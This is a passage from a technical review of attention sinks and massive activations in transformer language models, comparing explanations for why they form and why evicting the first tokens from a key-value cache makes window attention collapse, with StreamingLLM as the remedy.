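For Qwen2.5-7B the difference is small, though it counts against the idea that one layer is always responsible. The gap for Llama-3.1-8B is harder to dismiss, because further training rarely moves massive activations, so the DeepSeek version should resemble the original. The two definitions probably pick out different layers. Mao and colleagues look for a feed-forward output with a value above 100 and more than ten times the median, while Shi and colleagues look for the sharpest jump from one layer to the next. Shi and colleagues also place the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B at layer 7 and the base version at layer 6, which suggests that the jump is less clear-cut in this model.

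Shi and colleagues regard the sink as a consequence of the massive activation. Sun, Canziani and colleagues consider massive activations a convenient way to produce a sink but not a necessary one, because some of the models they trained had many sinks and hardly any massive activations. The early sinks in Qwen3 and Mistral-7B favour the second view. Mao and colleagues leave open why training builds the trigger at all. The fixed matrix $W_{VO}$ doesn't explain this either, since it describes only what the finished weights do.

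## What do sinks and massive activations do for the model?

Almost every standard transformer develops attention sinks and massive activations in training, so they probably lower the loss or follow from something that does. Researchers have proposed five explanations. Sinks and massive activations may supply a constant that the model needs, let an attention head do nothing, slow the mixing of information between tokens, help with prediction from nearby text, or limit gradients during training. For sinks, the do-nothing explanation has the best support. The size of the massive activations is harder to explain, and models vary widely in how much they depend on them.

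### A constant bias

Sun, Chen and colleagues argue that massive activations act as biases, fixed numbers that a network adds regardless of its input. The researchers overwrote the massive activations once, at the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the model run as usual. They measured the damage with perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the correct next token. A model with a perplexity of 5 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

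| Model | Massive activations | WikiText perplexity | Mean accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | set to their mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

The tasks offer two or four answers per question, so random guessing would score about 40%. Zeroing a few massive activations therefore reduces the models to chance on these tasks, while zeroing the same number of median-sized values does no harm. The means came from 100 unrelated texts, so the exact values can't carry information about the text being processed.

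Sun, Chen and colleagues also split the output of attention in LLaMA2-7B into two sums, where $C$ is the set of tokens with massive activations:

$$\sum_{i\le t} a_{t,i}\,v_i = \sum_{i\in C} a_{t,i}\,v_i + \sum_{i\notin C} a_{t,i}\,v_i$$

The first sum is nearly the same for every token $t$ and similar across texts, so attention in effect adds a fixed vector to every token.

If the model builds massive activations to get this fixed vector, then supplying one directly should make them unnecessary. To test this, Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each head an extra learned key $k'$ and value $v'$ that belong to no token:

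$$\text{output} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^\top\; k']}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)\begin{bmatrix} V\\ v'^\top\end{bmatrix}$$

Three GPT-2 models performed equally well at the end of training: a standard one, one with a learned sink token in front of every text, and one with explicit attention biases. Only the model with explicit biases had no massive activations.

Image models gave a similar result. Some versions of DINOv2 add "registers", extra tokens that don't represent any part of the image, and in the largest version one register holds the massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced all register vectors at every layer with their averages over 10,000 images. ImageNet accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in four model sizes, so the registers also work as constants.

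The zeroing result does not hold for all language models. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the intervention on 18 models, 17 of which had massive activations. The table gives WikiText perplexities for some of these models, measured with a start marker before each text.

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
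| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.14 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |

The values are constant in all 17 models, but removing them has little effect on about half. Perplexity rose into the thousands or far higher in six models, became 10 to 25 times higher in three, and changed by about 11% or less in the other eight.

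Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to tell the models that collapse from those that survive, only a weak tendency to collapse when the values jump early, stay level and drop at the end. In Falcon-2-11B, which survives, the values climb in several steps through the middle layers. It may survive because zeroing the values at their first appearance removes only the first step, and later layers can still add the rest. Similarly, Shi and colleagues removed the feed-forward block that normally produces massive activations in Qwen3-4B, and the activations still appeared. A model that survives the intervention may therefore still use massive activations.

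The collapses are also ambiguous, because zeroing the huge values does more than remove a constant. In the earlier LLaMA2-7B example, normalization shrinks an ordinary coordinate of the first token from 0.2 to 0.004. Without the huge values, it would enlarge the same coordinate to 1.0, and later layers would receive content from the first token that they did not receive in training. The collapse shows that the trained model relies on the huge values, but the reason could just as well be that they suppress this content as that they add a constant.

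The start marker matters mostly in Gemma models. Without it, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B have no massive activations, and perplexity rises from 6.40 to 311 million in Gemma-7B, from 8.05 to 57 in Gemma-2-2B, and from 6.38 to 123 in Gemma-2-9B. In LLaMA-2-7B the marker makes almost no difference (5.13 with it, 5.12 without). Gemma-2-9B is unusual because removing the marker hurts it far more than removing the marker's massive activations at one layer. Either later layers restore those activations or the marker does something else as well.

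Owen and colleagues also got worse results with explicit biases. In GPT-2, the biases again shrank the massive activations, but the model scored lower throughout training on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations. In a Llama-style model with one billion parameters, the largest activation rose from 1,416 to 1,512 with the biases, and mean accuracy on seven tasks fell from 50.3% to 49.6%. Attention went to the extra key from layer 3 to layer 6 and then returned to the start marker. The extra key eliminated massive activations in this model only when combined with a method that limits the variance of the weights during training.

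Explicit biases do work in GPT-2, but zeroing that model's massive activations hardly affects it. Most of the attention also moved to the extra key, so the sink did not vanish. Each query determines how much attention that key gets, so it is not a bias in the ordinary sense. The key gives a head a place for attention that it doesn't need elsewhere, so the experiment fits the do-nothing explanation at least as well as the bias explanation.

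### A way for a head to do nothing

A head's weights sum to one, so its output is always some weighted average of value vectors, and the model adds that output to the hidden state whether it helps or not. A token with a value vector close to zero offers a way out. If the sink $s$ receives a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the attention, then the head's output $o_t$ satisfies

$$\lVert o_t\rVert \le (1-\varepsilon)\lVert v_s\rVert + \varepsilon\,\max_{j\ne s}\lVert v_j\rVert$$

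Both terms are small when the sink takes nearly all the attention and has a small value vector. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) shows that in the limiting case, where the sink takes all the attention ($\varepsilon = 0$), the head adds exactly nothing only if the sink's value vector $v_s$ is zero. A head could also add nothing by weighting values so that they cancel, but the right weights would change with every text, whereas a sink works for any text.

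Sink tokens have small value vectors. Gu and colleagues found that the first token in LLaMA3-8B has a hidden state with a much larger norm than those of other tokens, but keys and values with much smaller norms. Its key still attracts attention because it points in nearly the same direction as most queries. They conclude that the sink acts as a bias on the keys alone, storing extra attention without contributing to the output.

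Some heads act as sinks on some inputs and are active on others. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) identifies a head in Llama 2-7B, L16H26, that is a sink on Wikipedia articles and active on code from GitHub. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler case in the first layer of Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start marker. In the paper's example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start marker the shortest, so the head makes a large update after an apostrophe and almost none otherwise. No feed-forward block comes before this head, so its sink can't depend on massive activations written by one.

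*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax attention needs a sink for a task in which the model must output nothing until a trigger token appears. Any single-layer softmax model whose error on this task approaches zero must put nearly all its attention on a fixed sink token at every position without a trigger. This is a limit on what such a model can express, so changing the optimizer or training schedule can't remove it. ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to one, can solve the task without a sink.

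Experiments on trained models also support this. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with sigmoid attention without normalization, which removes the requirement that attention weights sum to one, and no sinks formed in models of up to one billion parameters.

The theorem covers only one layer and one task, though. It shows that a head needs a sink if it has to do nothing, not that every head with a sink is doing nothing. Nearly all heads in LLaMA3-8B have sinks, and the model would be useless if nearly all its heads were idle. A head that gives 30% of its attention to the sink, just enough to count as having one, still passes on 70% of its usual output. For many heads, the sink must therefore reduce the output without shutting it off.

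Su, Zhang and colleagues favour the do-nothing explanation in their survey because it accounts for the small value vectors, the attention to delimiters and the huge activations. They note that it doesn't explain how high attention and small values come to reinforce each other during training, or why some sinks form away from the first token. Describing how a sink works also doesn't show what it is for. For example, *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in that model to specific parameters but leaves open whether the sink helps or harms the model.

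### A brake on mixing

Barbero and colleagues consider the whole network. Attention partly replaces each token's vector with an average of others, and repeated averaging makes the vectors more alike. In a transformer without residual connections or nonlinear steps, the distance between the tokens' vectors and their common average shrinks exponentially with depth, an effect called rank collapse. Real transformers have a milder problem. If a text ends with the same token twice, the hidden states of the two copies grow more alike as the preceding text gets longer.

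To find out what controls the mixing, Barbero and colleagues bound how strongly a small change in the input of token $i$ can affect the final hidden state of token $j$:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial h_j^{(L)}}{\partial h_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le c^{L} \sum_{i\to k_1\to\cdots\to j} \bar a^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}}\cdots\,\bar a^{(2)}_{k_2,k_1}\,\bar a^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

Here $\bar a$ is the attention weight between two tokens summed over heads, plus a term for information that stays at the same token, and the constant $c$ limits how much any layer can amplify a change. The sum runs over all routes by which information can travel from $i$ to $j$ in $L$ layers. Attention to the first token weakens these routes. The first token receives no information from later tokens, so no route between two later tokens can pass through it. If the sink takes 80% of the attention in every head, a route with three hops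 between ordinary tokens keeps at most $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, of the weight it could otherwise have.

More layers, more heads and longer texts all add routes, so Barbero and colleagues expected stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and they tested both predictions. The bound is only an upper limit, and its derivation treats the attention weights as fixed, even though changing the input would also change them.

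For training length, they trained models with about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the length of the training texts. Models trained on 128-token texts developed practically no sinks, and models trained on longer texts had many more, though all reached similar losses. For model size, they compared the three Llama 3.1 models on 170 prompts, with the strict threshold of 0.8:

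| Model | Layers | Heads | Share of heads with a sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.3% |

Both results fit the prediction, but the second could have other causes. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues increased a 7-billion-parameter model's training data from 100 billion to 200 billion tokens, its sink ratio rose from 46.0% to 63.3% with no change in model size or text length. Sinks seem to increase as a model gets better at its task, which could explain the second result because the larger Llama models are better.

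Barbero and colleagues' most direct evidence that sinks reduce mixing comes from Gemma 7B. They changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread through the hidden states. It spread much further when they left out the start marker. But Owen and colleagues found that Gemma 7B hardly works without its start marker, with a perplexity in the hundreds of millions. The experiment therefore compares a working model with one that hardly works, and changes might spread further in the second for many reasons.

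Their own training runs show how this dependence arises. They trained small models on 30 billion tokens, some with a start marker always in first place and some without one:

| Training | Text at test time | Sink ratio | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No start marker | plain | 65.15% | 2.70 |
| Marker always first | with marker | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| Marker always first | plain | 0.05% | 7.56 |

A model trained with a fixed marker forms its sink at that marker. If the marker is missing, the model loses both the sink and its ability to predict text. A model trained without a marker forms its sink at whatever token comes first. The two models reach nearly the same loss, so the extra sinks in the model with the marker don't measurably improve it at this scale.

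The need to limit mixing could also explain why sinks and massive activations occur together. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, an ICML 2026 paper, argues that sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink and the other tokens. Massive activations could do this through normalization, which shrinks the sink token's ordinary coordinates almost to zero, so little information specific to that token can reach the others. This would matter most for a sink at a period, which, unlike the first token, can contain information from earlier text.

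An intervention in the paper fits this division. With massive activations fully suppressed, removing the sink token's value vector can bring sinks back. Without a value vector, the sink can't leak anything, so massive activations have nothing to block.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that a model mixes tokens broadly in its early layers, computes with little mixing in the middle layers, and refines individual tokens in the final layers, with massive activations controlling the change from one phase to the next. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear as early as layer 2, so the broad mixing phase is very short.

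### Help with short-range prediction

The next token depends largely on the last few words, but softmax attention covers the whole text. A head that specializes in nearby tokens has to avoid attending to thousands of distant ones, and it can do so by putting its excess attention on the first token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues observed that heads with sinks otherwise attend mostly to tokens close to the query.

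They tested this explanation by training 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and changing which positions counted towards the loss. When only positions 1,024 to 4,096 counted, for instance, the model still processed the first 1,023 tokens, but its predictions there didn't affect the loss.

| Scored positions | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
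| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

(Sun, Canziani and colleagues matched the length of the test texts to each model's range, so the perplexities are not strictly comparable.)

When a model is trained to predict from short contexts, its sink ratio stays between 42% and 46%, whatever the maximum length, but the ratio falls to 13% or less when short contexts are left out. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that most sinks exist to support prediction from short contexts.

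The method of measurement weakens that conclusion. Every sink ratio comes from texts of 64 tokens, and for the last four models in the table, none of those 64 positions counted towards the loss during training. The low ratios show that these models have few sinks in the first 64 tokens of a text, but the models may still have strong sinks at position 3,000. The explanation is also a little odd, because a token at position 3,000 has much more distant text to ignore than a token at position 50, and so should need the sink more.

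The last column of the table is less expected. When the range narrows from 1 to 4,096 to 1,024 to 4,096, the sink ratio drops from 46.0% to 13.0%, but the largest value grows tenfold, from 3,818 to 38,470. The size of massive activations evidently doesn't indicate how many sinks a model has. In another experiment, the team turned off weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero during training. The largest value again rose, to 12,275, while the sink ratio fell to 33.8%. This makes sense because normalization removes almost all information about how large the dominant values are.

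### A response to gradients in training

If attention receives only the direction of a hidden state, it is puzzling that training makes the values so large. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the answer in backpropagation, which works backwards through the network to find how each number affects the loss. Training uses the resulting derivatives, called gradients, to adjust the weights.

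Let $g_t$ be the gradient that arrives at a head's output for token $t$. The gradient for the value vector of the sink is then

$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal L = \sum_{t} a_{t,s}\, g_t$$

Every token that attends to the sink sends part of its gradient there. If the $g_t$ share a common average $\mu$, the expected squared length of the sum of these contributions is at least $M_s^2\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, where $M_s$ is the total attention the sink receives. A token that receives half the attention of 4,000 others has an $M_s$ of about 2,000, while an ordinary token's is around 1 or less. Chen and Yao call the result a gradient sink.

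A large hidden state reduces this pressure. On the way back through RMSNorm, the gradient shrinks roughly in proportion to the size of the input:

$$\lVert J(x)\rVert \le \frac{\max_i|\gamma_i|}{\text{rms}(x)}$$

Here $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the normalization step, $\gamma$ holds the step's learned constants, and $\text{rms}(x)$ is the root mean square of the coordinates of $x$. In the LLaMA2-7B example, $\text{rms}(x)$ is about 46 at the first token and 0.4 at an ordinary one, so the bound is more than 100 times tighter at the first token. According to this explanation, the sink comes first, and the massive activation grows because it limits how much of the sink's gradients reaches the rest of the network.

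Chen and Yao trained Llama-style models with 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters and recorded gradients throughout training. The gradients for keys and values spiked at the first token, several times more strongly for values than for keys. The gradients for queries did not spike there, since each query affects only its own token's output. RMSNorm shrank the gradient passing back through it almost exactly in inverse proportion to the hidden state's norm. As a result, the total gradient at the first token changed little across an attention block, except in the first layer.

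They then gave the model another way to limit these gradients. Their modification, V-scale, multiplies each value vector by a factor that depends on its own length:

$$\hat v = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2 + C}\; v$$

The constant $C$ is learned separately for each head. A value vector whose squared length is ten times $C$ keeps 91% of its length, and one whose squared length is a tenth of $C$ keeps 9%. Sinks have short value vectors, so V-scale mainly affects them, and it weakens their gradients in a similar way. V-scale does not change the formula for the attention weights. In models trained with V-scale, sinks were as strong as in models trained without it, and slightly stronger in several layers, but the first token's hidden state and the feed-forward outputs that enlarge it were clearly smaller. The loss was also slightly lower.

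This is good evidence that a model can keep its sinks with much smaller massive activations, and it agrees with the normalization experiments of Sun, Canziani and colleagues. It is weaker evidence that gradients explain the massive activations, because V-scale also shrinks the sink's value vector in the forward pass, so less can leak from the sink to other tokens. If massive activations exist to prevent such leaks, as the ICML paper proposes, this effect should by itself make them smaller. Scaling down the gradients without changing the forward computation would distinguish between the two explanations. Chen and Yao acknowledge that they tested only small Llama-style models and that they explain why massive activations are useful once sinks exist, but not fully how either develops.

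### Where the explanations conflict

Several of the five explanations describe the same operation. A head that sends its attention to a token with a short, fixed value vector adds a small constant, does almost nothing and mixes in little from other tokens. Barbero and colleagues treat heads that do nothing as the way a model limits mixing. The gradient explanation can be combined with any of these, because it concerns the size of the massive activations, given that the sink exists.

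If sinks supply a constant bias, fixed parameters could replace them, but if they let a head do nothing at some tokens and not at others, a replacement must respond to the current token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with different gates on the attention output. Sinks persisted with fixed gates but nearly disappeared with per-head or per-channel gates computed from the token's current hidden state, which favours the do-nothing explanation for sinks. Massive activations may still be constants, since they keep the sink's key and value the same from text to text.

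The explanations that really conflict are the brake on mixing and short-range prediction, because they imply opposite effects of text length. A model trained on long contexts should need sinks most if they hold back mixing and least if they serve short-range prediction. Barbero and colleagues found that sinks increase with the context length used in training, starting from almost none at 128 tokens. But Sun, Canziani and colleagues found a sink ratio of 42.1% with a maximum training length of only 256 tokens, and hardly more at 4,096. Their models had nearly 60 times as many parameters as Barbero and colleagues' and trained on 20 times as many tokens, so training length may matter only while sinks are still forming. A more direct test would be to take the models scored from position 1,024 onwards and measure their sink ratio on texts of several thousand tokens. A high ratio would favour the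 brake on mixing. It would also fit the gradient explanation, which can account for values of 38,470 only if there are strong sinks somewhere. A low ratio would favour short-range prediction and leave those values unexplained.

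## Why does a model fail when its first tokens are evicted?

A model fails without its first tokens because its attention heads use them to absorb excess attention. When those tokens are evicted, softmax redistributes that attention among the remaining tokens, so a head that would have added almost nothing to the hidden state adds a large update instead. Xiao and colleagues observed this failure in window attention, which keeps only the keys and values of the most recent tokens. It worked until the cache was full, then failed as soon as it dropped the first tokens.

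### Perplexity with and without the first tokens

Xiao and colleagues ran Llama-2-13B on the first book of PG19, a collection of long books. The book has 65,000 tokens, and the cache had room for 1,024.

| Cache contents | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Last 1,024 tokens | 5,158 |
| First 4 tokens and last 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 newlines in place of the first tokens, and last 1,020 | 5.60 |

A perplexity of 5,158 means that Llama-2 is as uncertain as if it were choosing at random among 5,158 tokens, about a sixth of its 32,000-token vocabulary. Keeping the first four tokens in place of four recent ones repairs the model. The content of those four hardly matters, which fits the finding of Sun, Canziani and colleagues that normalization turns almost any first token into nearly the same vector. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* reports that zeroing the start marker's own embedding and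 leaving only its learned position vector preserved 99.7% of the attention to the first position.

Models differ enormously in how much they need the first tokens. Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity on 400,000 tokens of PG19 with a cache of 4,096 tokens for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the others. The columns give the number of first tokens in the cache:

| Model | None | One | Two | Four | Eight |
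|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 | 12.02 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 | 14.98 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 | 9.54 |

When their first tokens are evicted, Falcon-7B and Pythia-12B get worse but keep working, while Llama-2-7B becomes useless. Some models may have substitute sinks later in the text. Falcon-40B, unlike MPT, has massive activations at delimiters and common words as well as at the first token. Falcon-7B might have them too, which would leave a sink inside the window after the first token is gone, but this is a guess based on the larger model.

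Keeping the first token is enough to restore performance in three of the four models. Llama-2-7B recovers most of its performance with one token but needs the first four to recover fully. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to its training data. The developers put a start marker before each paragraph and then cut the text into chunks, so each chunk began with a mostly random token. Xiao and colleagues argue that without a constant first token, the model learned to spread its sink over several tokens.

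The collapse also affects chat models. Xiao and colleagues joined the school science questions in ARC-Easy into one long stream. Llama-2-70B-Chat answered 91.29% correctly when given the questions one at a time. On the stream, it scored 0.12% with window attention and 91.37% when the first four tokens were also kept.

### What eviction does to one head

Suppose that a head gives the sink a share $a$ of its attention and that the sink's value vector is $v$. Let $r$ be the average of all the other value vectors, with their weights scaled up to sum to one. The head's output is

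$$o = a\,v + (1-a)\,r$$

After eviction, softmax distributes all the attention over the other tokens in the same proportions as before, so the new output is simply $r$. Solving the equation for $r$ and subtracting $o$ gives the change:

$$r - o = \frac{a}{1-a}\,(o - v)$$

The formula is exact for one head at one step if the query and the other keys and values stay the same. *CAOTE* (2025) derived an earlier version. *PeekKV* (Go and Park, 2026) uses this one to score each cached token by how much its removal would change the output, then deletes the tokens with the lowest scores. It has no special rule to protect the sink, because the sink's large share of attention usually gives it a high score.

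Sink tokens have small value vectors. If $v$ is close to zero, the new output is

$$r \approx \frac{o}{1-a}$$

The output keeps its direction but becomes 1.9 times as long if the sink share $a$ was 0.467, and ten times as long if it was 0.9. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes the factor $1-a$ as a gate, a number between zero and one that scales what a head gathers from the other tokens. Evicting the sink sets every gate to one. Because $a$ varies across heads and tokens, no fixed rescaling could restore the original outputs.

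The head in the earlier example gave 75% of its attention to the first token and 0.025% to each of 1,000 others. Without the first token, each of the others gets 0.1%. They are still irrelevant, but the head now adds the average of their value vectors at four times the strength.

In some heads, the sink's value vector partly cancels the contributions of other tokens, so assuming that $v$ is close to zero is too simple. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) examined value vectors in Llama-3.1-8B after each head's output matrix had mapped them back to the hidden state. The sink's vector was short, but it pointed partly against those of ordinary tokens, with a cosine similarity of about −0.2. The ordinary tokens' vectors had a similarity of about +0.2 with one another, so many small attention weights on them add up in a shared direction, which the sink's vector partly offsets.

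Even a small opposing vector matters when the sink share is high. Say that $v$ is a fifth as long as $r$ and has a cosine similarity of −0.2 with it:

| Sink share | Growth if $v$ is zero | Growth with the opposing $v$ | Change in direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.467 | 1.9 times | 1.9 times | 10° |
| 0.9 | 10 times | 5.3 times | 70° |

When the sink's share of attention is 0.9, evicting it makes the head's output grow less than the simple formula predicts, because the sink's own vector made up much of the original output. The output's direction also changes by 70°, so the head adds a quite different vector than it did before.

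Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested whether the opposing vector matters by shrinking it in layers 2 to 30, on 128 texts of 1,024 tokens. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector got shorter. In the head they plotted, setting the vector to zero moved all the weak outputs into the narrow range of directions that ordinary value vectors occupy. Their experiment left the attention weights unchanged, but eviction changes them too, so it both removes the opposing vector and amplifies everything that vector was opposing.

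### From one head to the later layers

Xiao and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B, the 4,096th token of a long text often gives the first token more than half of its attention in all but the two lowest layers. When a head gives the first token half of its attention, evicting that token roughly doubles the head's output.

The next normalization step, RMSNorm, corrects the length of the hidden state but not the change in direction caused by the enlarged update. Suppose the hidden state has length 1 and the attention block adds an update of length 0.1 at a right angle to it. The hidden state turns by 6°. An update twice as long turns it by 11°, and one ten times as long turns it by 45°. The feed-forward block and the next layer then receive a vector unlike those they received in training, so they compute different updates and queries. The next layer's heads have also lost their sink, and the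 error can build up over the remaining layers.

The damage then spreads through the cache to later tokens. At the moment of eviction, the window holds only keys and values that the model computed while the sink was available. The model computes the keys and values for each new token without the sink, and these gradually replace the earlier ones. With a window of 1,024 tokens, all the earlier ones are gone after another 1,024 tokens.

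No published study seems to have tracked a language model's hidden states after evicting its sink, so this account of the later layers rests on the formula, perplexity and indirect evidence. The closest experiment uses image models. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* distinguishes sinks with tiny value vectors from those with ordinary ones, and measures how interventions change the final-layer vectors of the image patches. For sinks with tiny value vectors, setting the value to zero changed the patch vectors little, while removing the attention to the sink changed them much more. Only removing the attention makes softmax redistribute the sink's share, so the redistribution causes the harm for these sinks. However, image models have no causal mask or cache of earlier tokens, and the Llama-3.1-8B result suggests that the sink's value matters more in language models.

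Li, Li and Lan (2026), in *MomentKV*, measured attention outputs in a language model after a different kind of eviction. They kept 128 of 4,096 tokens in LLaMA-3-8B, choosing those that had received the most attention, which should normally include the sink. For a set of evicted tokens that held a share $w$ of the attention, the error is

$$o - o_{\text{kept}} = w\,(o_{\text{evicted}} - o_{\text{kept}})$$

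where the two outputs on the right come from the evicted and the kept tokens alone. The evicted tokens held less than 8% of the attention on average, but the outputs changed by more than 20%, and by more than 60% in the lowest layers. The two partial outputs were almost perpendicular, so the kept tokens could not stand in for the others. By comparison, evicting a sink with a value near zero changes a head's output by 100% if the sink held half the attention and by 900% if it held nine tenths.

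Barbero and colleagues examined hidden states in Gemma 7B without its start marker, and its attention also became more evenly spread. But they left the marker out of the input from the beginning, instead of processing a text normally and then deleting the marker's cache entries. A direct test would run the same text with and without the sink in the cache and compare the hidden states layer by layer.

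### How StreamingLLM keeps the sink

StreamingLLM needs no further training. It changes which entries stay in the cache and how the model numbers them:

1. The model processes the text as usual and stores each token's value and key. It stores the key before rotary encoding rotates it.
2. Once the cache is full, each new token pushes out the oldest entry, except that the first four tokens always stay.
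3. The model numbers the remaining entries by their place in the cache, not by their place in the text, and rotates the stored keys to match.
4. The new token gets the next number, and attention runs as usual over the four first tokens and the recent window.

For example, if the cache holds tokens 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8 when token 9 arrives, the eight tokens get positions 0 to 7, with no gap for the missing tokens 4 and 5.

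StreamingLLM numbers tokens by their position in the cache, which keeps every distance within the cache's size. With the original positions, the distance from the newest token to the sink would grow into the millions, far beyond any distance in training. Because a token's position in the cache changes as the window moves, StreamingLLM stores keys before rotating them. MPT uses ALiBi, which lowers an attention score in proportion to distance. StreamingLLM also calculates this penalty from cache positions, so the penalty on the sink doesn't keep growing with the text.

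The first token's stored key and value depend on no other token, so the model can reuse them indefinitely.

Xiao and colleagues ran StreamingLLM on 4 million tokens with Llama-2, MPT, Falcon and Pythia models of up to 70 billion parameters, and perplexity stayed stable. LM-Infinite, a method from the same year, combines a similar attention pattern with a limit on the relative distances between tokens. According to Xiao's MIT HAN Lab retrospective, *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, Hugging Face added StreamingLLM to its main software library in December 2023, and NVIDIA added it to TensorRT-LLM a month later.

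### Why recomputing the window also works

A slower method avoids the collapse without keeping any of the original first tokens. For every new token, it discards the cache and reruns the model on only the most recent tokens. Xiao and colleagues used this method as their standard of quality, and StreamingLLM nearly matched its perplexity on texts of 20,000 tokens. Recomputation is slow because each step repeats the attention between all pairs of tokens in the window, and StreamingLLM was up to 22.2 times faster per token.

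Recomputation probably works because it creates a new sink. Gu and colleagues found that a sink needs no special start marker, so whichever token now comes first can become one. The model then computes the rest of the window with that sink in place.

In window attention, the oldest remaining token does not become a sink just because it is now first in the cache. The model computed its key and value when it had many earlier tokens to attend to. Renumbering it as position 0 would not help much either, because Kiya and colleagues' experiments showed that a sink depends far more on what a token could attend to in the early layers than on its key's position.

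The comparison shows that the model's dependence on sinks causes the collapse. *Sliding Window Attention Training for Efficient Large Language Models* (2025) also attributes the failure of window attention to the loss of information from discarded tokens. That loss does limit what the model can remember, but it can't explain a perplexity in the thousands, because recomputation discards the same text and still predicts well.

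### Training a model with its own sink

If a model uses several first tokens as sinks because it never had a constant one, a dedicated sink token should reduce the number to one. Xiao and colleagues trained three models with 160 million parameters to test this. The first was a standard model. The second had a learned sink token in front of every training text. The third used softmax-off-by-one, a variant that adds 1 to the denominator:

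$$a_i = \frac{\exp(x_i)}{1 + \sum_j \exp(x_j)}$$

The weights can now sum to less than one, so a head can output almost nothing without a sink. The extra 1 has the same effect as a token whose key and value are both zero, and Xiao and colleagues call it a zero sink. They also trained a model with two sink tokens. All perplexities are for a cache of 1,024 tokens on one book:

| Model | No first tokens | One | Two | Four |
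|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
| Zero sink | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
| One sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.01 | 18.02 |
| Two sink tokens | 1,262 | 25.73 | 18.05 | 18.05 |

A model trained with a dedicated sink token reaches a perplexity of 18.01 when that one token is kept in the cache, while the standard model needs its first two tokens to reach 18.05. Adding the sink token didn't harm training or accuracy on seven benchmarks. A second sink token brings no further benefit, and the model comes to depend on both.

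A dedicated sink also makes a model more fragile. Without any first tokens, the standard model's perplexity rises only to 27.87, but the model with one sink token reaches 1,235. Barbero and colleagues' small model with a fixed start marker had a perplexity of about 1,900 when the marker was missing. A model that always has the same sink during training seems not to develop a substitute.

The figure of 29,214 is harder to interpret. If Xiao and colleagues counted the zero sink as a first token, as they did with the learned ones, then the model ran with ordinary softmax in that column, and the figure measures the damage from removing the extra 1. If they left the 1 in place, the model had come to depend on its real first tokens despite the extra 1. Either way, the zero sink alone was not enough, because perplexity kept falling as the cache held more first tokens.

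A likely reason is that the zero sink's score is fixed at 0. To give it 90% of the attention in a window of 1,000 tokens, a head has to push the average token's score down to about −9. A learned sink token has its own key, so a query can raise that key's score directly. As a compromise, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models replace the constant with a number that each head learns. Eviction can't delete this number because it is a model parameter, not a cache entry.

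### Stable perplexity is not memory

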